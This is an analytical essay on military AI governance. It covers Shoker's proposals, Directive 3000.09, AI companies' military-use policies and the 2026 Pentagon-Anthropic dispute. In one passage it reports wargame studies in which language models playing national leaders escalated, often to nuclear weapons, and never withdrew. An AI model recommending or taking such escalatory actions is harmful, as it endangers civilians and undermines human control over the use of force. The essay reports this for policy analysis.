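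Joint red teaming and table-top exercises bring people together before a crisis. In red teaming, participants try to make a model reveal dangerous abilities and share what they find. In a table-top exercise, officials talk through an imagined emergency and learn how the other side makes decisions, which should make its real behaviour easier to interpret. As a precedent, the paper cites Locked Shields, a cyber defence exercise that drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. But a NATO-affiliated centre runs it, so it is better evidence that friendly states can work together than that rivals can. The paper acknowledges that even simulations are hard to organise where trust is low.

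The last proposal is for AI companies to share datasets and evaluations, such as collections of requests about chemical or biological weapons that a model should refuse. This would mostly limit the spread of dangerous knowledge, and would reduce misperception only indirectly, by building trust between companies in different countries. US export rules restrict some of the information, and refusals can only cover dangers already discovered. The participants also doubted that offers of data would attract the United States or China, which already have plenty.

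Companies could adopt system cards, watermarks and shared tests without waiting for a treaty, but these would be of limited use to a general who has only minutes to interpret a radar track. Hotlines and incident reports would matter more in a crisis, but they depend on rival states being willing to talk. The participants did not know which incentives would persuade different states to take part.

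### Shoker on a ban and on voluntary measures

Shoker takes a more demanding position in the 2018 thesis, siding with those who want to stop the development of autonomous weapons. Only 22 countries supported this at the UN in 2017. But Shoker thinks campaigners overlook how officials use the language of risk to get around established rules, and says campaigners must also confront targeting based on predicted danger. Otherwise, commanders could still order signature strikes even if autonomous weapons were banned.

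The 2023 paper presents its voluntary measures as a complement to the UN talks. Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on particular types of arms, so they don't cover general-purpose models that can affect a conflict without being weapons. Voluntary measures need fewer parties, are easier to change or abandon, and can become formal rules.

The two positions are compatible, since a person can want a treaty for weapons and voluntary measures for everything else. Nothing in the paper suggests that Shoker gave up on a ban. However, a government that dislikes treaties could present its voluntary commitments as a reason not to sign one, and the paper does not discuss this risk.

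Confidence-building measures are less suited to the thesis's demand about risk-based targeting. They help states that fear each other, but they don't give villagers living under drones a way to contact the Pentagon. The paper lists human rights abuses among the workshop's concerns, yet even its proposals on system cards and published procedures would not require a government to disclose how it decides who is a combatant.

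### Developments up to late 2026

The UN talks now have much more support but still have not produced a treaty. By the mid-point of the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. This figure cannot be compared directly with the 22 countries of 2017, because a binding instrument could regulate some of these weapons without banning them all.

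The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the Stop Killer Robots campaign, complained that armies were already using the technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle". The campaign's concerns now seem closer to what Shoker asked for in 2018.

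The international summits on responsible military AI run alongside the UN process. In 2025, a commission linked to the summits published a guidance report that, according to The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (2025), offers practical recommendations. Such recommendations can shape how armed forces buy and test systems, but they are not binding.

Of the paper's measures, those that companies can take alone have advanced furthest. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4 before the workshop paper came out, and by mid-2023 leading companies had promised the White House that they would work on provenance and watermarks for images and audio. These steps were meant mainly to protect consumers and inform the public, not to reassure rival militaries. Between states, the clearest step came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle that humans should keep control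 over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but without any means of verifying it. In September 2026, an OpenAI executive still described communication between the two countries as a "starting place", as Capelouto (2026) reported in *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*.

An early study tested five language models that are now long out of date, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in simulated crises resembling Russia's invasion of Ukraine or a Chinese threat to Taiwan. Almost all of them tended to escalate, in some cases to nuclear weapons, according to Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*.

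In a study from early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, each model played a national leader and received intelligence assessments, a set of escalation options and a chain of command. Payne reported that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games, and that no model ever chose to give in or withdraw.

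These results are a reason not to let a model make such decisions, but they are weaker evidence about a model that advises a human leader. The leader could reject the advice, and a model may take more risks in a game than it would recommend in a real crisis. Simulations with human leaders and AI advisers would more closely resemble the inadvertent escalation that the workshop paper describes. Rival governments could also run these simulations together as tabletop exercises, using invented countries so neither side had to reveal its war plans.

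## AI companies' military-use rules and human judgement over weapons

AI companies also set limits on what their own government may do with their models, and in early 2026 the Pentagon refused to accept Anthropic's. Anthropic had won a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered suppliers on 9 January to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recounts that Anthropic was willing to loosen its terms but would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree, and it refused on the 26th. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's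 technology, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut its products out of defence work. OpenAI accepted wording that allowed "all lawful purposes".

Shoker probably drafted the Substack essay on 27 February 2026, the day the ultimatum ran out. In it, Shoker complains that AI companies' rules on military use are vague and change often, which lets company leaders "preserve 'optionality'".

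OpenAI's record supports the point about change. In January 2024 the company ended its complete ban on military use by deleting "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute complained that the remaining language was vague and left enforcement unclear. Two years later OpenAI had agreed to military use for all lawful purposes. Its competitors moved in the same direction. Briefly's *How AI Companies Got Caught Up in US Military Efforts* describes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as united against military use at the start of 2024. By the end of November 2024, Meta and Anthropic had opened their models to the armed forces.

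The motive is harder to establish. Shoker commented on drafts of these policies, so their view that leaders wanted room to manoeuvre carries some weight, but the essay offers no internal evidence for it. Another, more mundane explanation is that a company selling one model for many purposes cannot foresee what an air force will do with it. But such a company could still give a clear answer about a case it already knows of, and in Shoker's main example, OpenAI did not.

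### Four phrases and a drone swarm

The example is a trial by the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Bloomberg reported that the trial, meant to develop drone swarms, used OpenAI's open-source models. The model turns an officer's spoken orders into digital commands for the drones. On 12 February, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that this use would have to comply with OpenAI's usage policy. Shoker points out that the policy can be read as allowing or forbidding this use, depending on whether a voice tool in a kill chain counts as helping to build a weapon.

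Officials and companies have used four phrases to describe the limits on work like this. The table shows how each phrase applies to the trial and to a hypothetical version in which the model also picks the targets.

| Phrase | Model only turns speech into commands | Model also picks targets |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Allowed | Allowed, usually after senior review |
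| "All lawful purposes" | Allowed | Allowed if the attacks obey the law of war |
| "Non-offensive" | Arguably allowed | Forbidden on any natural reading |
| Not used to "direct" autonomous weapons | Unclear | Apparently forbidden, though the contract is less clear |

The first phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. Its current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to leave the people who command or operate a weapon able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that rejects any "fixed, one-size-fits-all level" of judgement. Nobody has to approve each shot. A commander can exercise judgement by studying the area and deciding to launch a weapon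 that then works alone.

Under the directive, the swarm's classification depends on what the officer can order it to do. If it can obey only orders such as "attack the four tanks by the bridge", the officer has selected the targets and the weapon is semi-autonomous. If it can also obey "attack any tanks in the valley", the swarm selects the targets, because a general class of targets does not count as a specific group. Three senior officials would then normally have to approve it before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive this for urgent military need. An early trial might come before either review. The classification also depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that some fielded weapons are capable of full autonomy and are semi-autonomous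 only because of policy.

"All lawful purposes" allows whatever the law does not forbid. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, so either version of the swarm could be allowed. The phrase also offers less protection than it may appear to, because Directive 3000.09 is a department policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. Congress requires only that the defence secretary notify its defence committees of changes within 30 days.

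According to the Belfer Center (2025), Google used the term "non-offensive" in 2018 to defend its work on Project Maven, which the Pentagon had set up in April 2017 to speed up its use of machine learning. Software that turns speech into commands doesn't choose a target or carry a warhead, so a company could call it non-offensive even when the command is to attack.

OpenAI promised "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". In ordinary English, a program that passes orders to drones might well be directing them. OpenAI could answer that the officer directs the drones and the model only translates the orders. Shoker predicted that OpenAI would accept its models being part of an autonomous weapon system and look for a permitted role within it. The contract language OpenAI published is consistent with her prediction. It rules out using the model to direct autonomous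 weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement, a looser standard than control, so it is hard to know what the clause forbids.

### Whether a company can judge its component alone

Shoker thinks companies mislead people when they describe only their own part of a weapon. "The least AIish component of the AI weapons system is the trigger," Shoker writes. Most of the AI works earlier in the kill chain, where it finds, identifies and tracks targets, so it means little that a company's software never fires the weapon.

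Shoker compares OpenAI's position with Google's in 2018. Google supplied object-detection software, and Shoker calls its defence of this work a "comms stunt". Google may have been trying to calm its critics and employees, or it may have misunderstood how people and machines share decisions in war. Detection comes early in the kill chain, so if the software labels a farm truck as a military vehicle, everyone who acts later starts from that mistake. Many of Google's employees also rejected the company's defence, and after their protests Google decided not to renew the contract.

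*Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank that wants the military to prepare for software-driven war, also proposes treating the kill chain itself as a weapon system. This would be a large change because Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets seems to fall outside it.

Taken literally, though, the component argument covers too much. A drone swarm also needs batteries and weather forecasts, but few people would say that a forecaster builds weapons. It would be more useful to ask how an error in the component could change who gets hurt. If the voice tool drops the word "not" from "do not fire on the trucks", for example, the drones may kill people whom the officer meant to spare. But applying this test requires knowing what the rest of the system does, which a developer may not know if customers can download its model and run it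 themselves.

### Whether Anthropic's demand matched existing policy

Shoker writes that Anthropic's request "is the status quo in American policy", because Directive 3000.09 already requires human judgement. This is mistaken, because Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out a use that the directive allows after review. The Congressional Research Service primer states that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports". Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, also told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

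In the essay, Shoker asks why the Pentagon would fight a company that seemingly agreed with it, and suggests that the two sides misunderstood each other, that the Pentagon took the refusal as an affront to its authority, or that they really disagreed about what human judgement requires. The documents point to a simpler answer, which is that Anthropic's terms would have taken away an option the Pentagon had under its own rules. Officials may also have resented the challenge, but there was a concrete disagreement.

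Shoker's mistake is common, even at the Pentagon. In June 2026 a defence official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A human in the loop normally means a person who selects each target or target group, and the directive does not require such a person for every weapon.

Shoker's criticism of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has the same problem. Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to power them. Shoker concludes that he is open to weapons that would be "less restrictive than the US policy that currently exists". But the policy already allows autonomous weapons that pass testing and review. His position would be looser only if he wanted to skip those steps, and his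 statement about reliability suggests the opposite. Shoker adds that they hope they have misunderstood him.

Shoker's warning that Anthropic's limit may not last is better supported. Amodei based his objection to autonomous weapons on reliability, and models have improved quickly. Anthropic could drop the limit once it decides they are reliable enough, and Shoker complains that outsiders do not know what standard it would use.

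The essay also mistakenly calls the directive the "Project Maven" memo. They are separate documents, and the Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012, more than four years before it set up Maven. Shoker's argument doesn't depend on this error.

### Why legality is a weak limit

Shoker objects to "all lawful purposes" because governments reinterpret the law when it gets in their way, and this objection applies however strict the directive is. Shoker cites the Bush administration's "torture memos", in which government lawyers defended brutal interrogations, and the Obama administration's exclusion of some civilians from the collateral damage count. When AI company employees asked whether "all lawful purposes" protects against misuse, Shoker told them that it depends, and that they had to decide whether they trusted their leaders to respond if something went wrong.

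The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) raises the concern that AI could enable new surveillance even when nobody distorts the law's meaning. An agency might legally buy several sets of data about Americans and use AI to infer whom they know and what they intend. Tech Policy Press goes further and argues that companies should follow international human rights principles, because governments and their laws do not always serve the public.

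Even a strict reading of Directive 3000.09 would leave gaps. As the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic points out, the directive does not bind the CIA, which carried out some of the drone strikes Shoker studied.

In the thesis, Shoker also criticised the 2012 version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09*, for not addressing the criteria used to pick targets. The 2023 version directs the department to take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias in its AI, and it requires reviewers to check that a weapon's target-selection logic accounts for risks to people who are not targets. It still gives no criteria for deciding that someone is a combatant, relying instead on the law of war and the rules of engagement (the military's orders on when its forces may fire).

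A reasonable defence of this is that one directive has to cover both guns that shoot down missiles and drones that hunt people, and no single list of criteria would suit both. But the armed forces often keep their rules of engagement secret, so the public cannot check the criteria there either.

The directive's safeguards also depend heavily on what commanders intend. Its guidelines are meant to reduce "unintended engagements", chiefly attacks on people commanders or operators did not mean to target. If a commander's criteria treat unidentified men near a compound as fighters, and a drone kills a farmer there, the farmer was an intended target, so the weapon arguably worked as designed. Shoker's criticism of the 2012 text therefore still applies to the current one.

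### Replies and later events

The Pentagon mainly replies that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use. Officials also worried that Anthropic might interfere with operations. According to the Congressional Research Service, the dispute grew after Anthropic reportedly asked how the military had used Claude, which news reports had linked to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. The Pentagon has a fair point, since commanders cannot easily plan around software whose supplier may object during an operation, and Amodei is not an elected official. Shoker partly agrees, writing that democracy cannot survive on "the goodwill of CEOs".

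Anthropic replied that it was excluding only two uses. OpenAI maintained that it could accept the Pentagon's wording and keep its own limits. Within days OpenAI amended the contract to add language against surveillance of Americans, but this did not resolve the question about "direct". Bloomberg then reported that Anthropic had itself bid for drone-swarm work. If so, Anthropic also believed its model could have an acceptable role in a swarm, and it is as fair to ask Anthropic as OpenAI where that role ends.

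Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security work, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems. An official ordered the removal in March, with a 180-day limit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The ruling concerned the risk of relying on Anthropic, so it did not settle whether a model like Claude is fit to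 run a weapon.

The Pentagon has also become less dependent on any one supplier. By May it had cleared eight companies to work on classified networks. According to an analysis from Fudan University, this weakens each company's ability to enforce its own rules. A company that refuses a use must now expect a competitor to accept it.

The policy on weapons may soon change as well. On 5 June, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would manage the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego 2026). By early December, there was still no public sign of a new text. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should write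 the human role into law. The Senate's draft defence bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define the phrase either.

The Pentagon is preparing to use many more drones. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command for autonomous weapons is due to begin operating by October 2027. Swarms like the one in the trial could become ordinary equipment, which makes it more urgent to know what the companies allow.

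### Shoker's demand for transparency

Shoker wants AI companies to be much more open with the public and their own employees about which military uses they permit. Shoker argues that people affected by military AI face "black boxes all the way down": large language models are hard to interpret, defence and intelligence agencies hide much of their work as a matter of policy, and fighting and disinformation make it difficult to learn what happened in a war zone.

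In one example from the Iran war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labelled as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS also cites reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the campaign. These reports do not establish that a model helped select the school. To find out, an investigator would need the software's records, the Pentagon's targeting files and reliable evidence from the site, none of which is public.

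The Pentagon must already give congressional committees a yearly report on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and tell Congress when it waives the senior review. But these requirements apply to weapons, so they may not cover software that recommends targets to a person. System cards also don't disclose what a military contract allows.

Shoker does not list exactly what the companies should publish, and there are good reasons to keep some details of military contracts secret. But OpenAI and Anthropic could still answer the question about the drone swarm. Each could state whether it allows its models to pass a spoken attack order to an armed drone, and whether the answer changes if the drone then chooses its own target.
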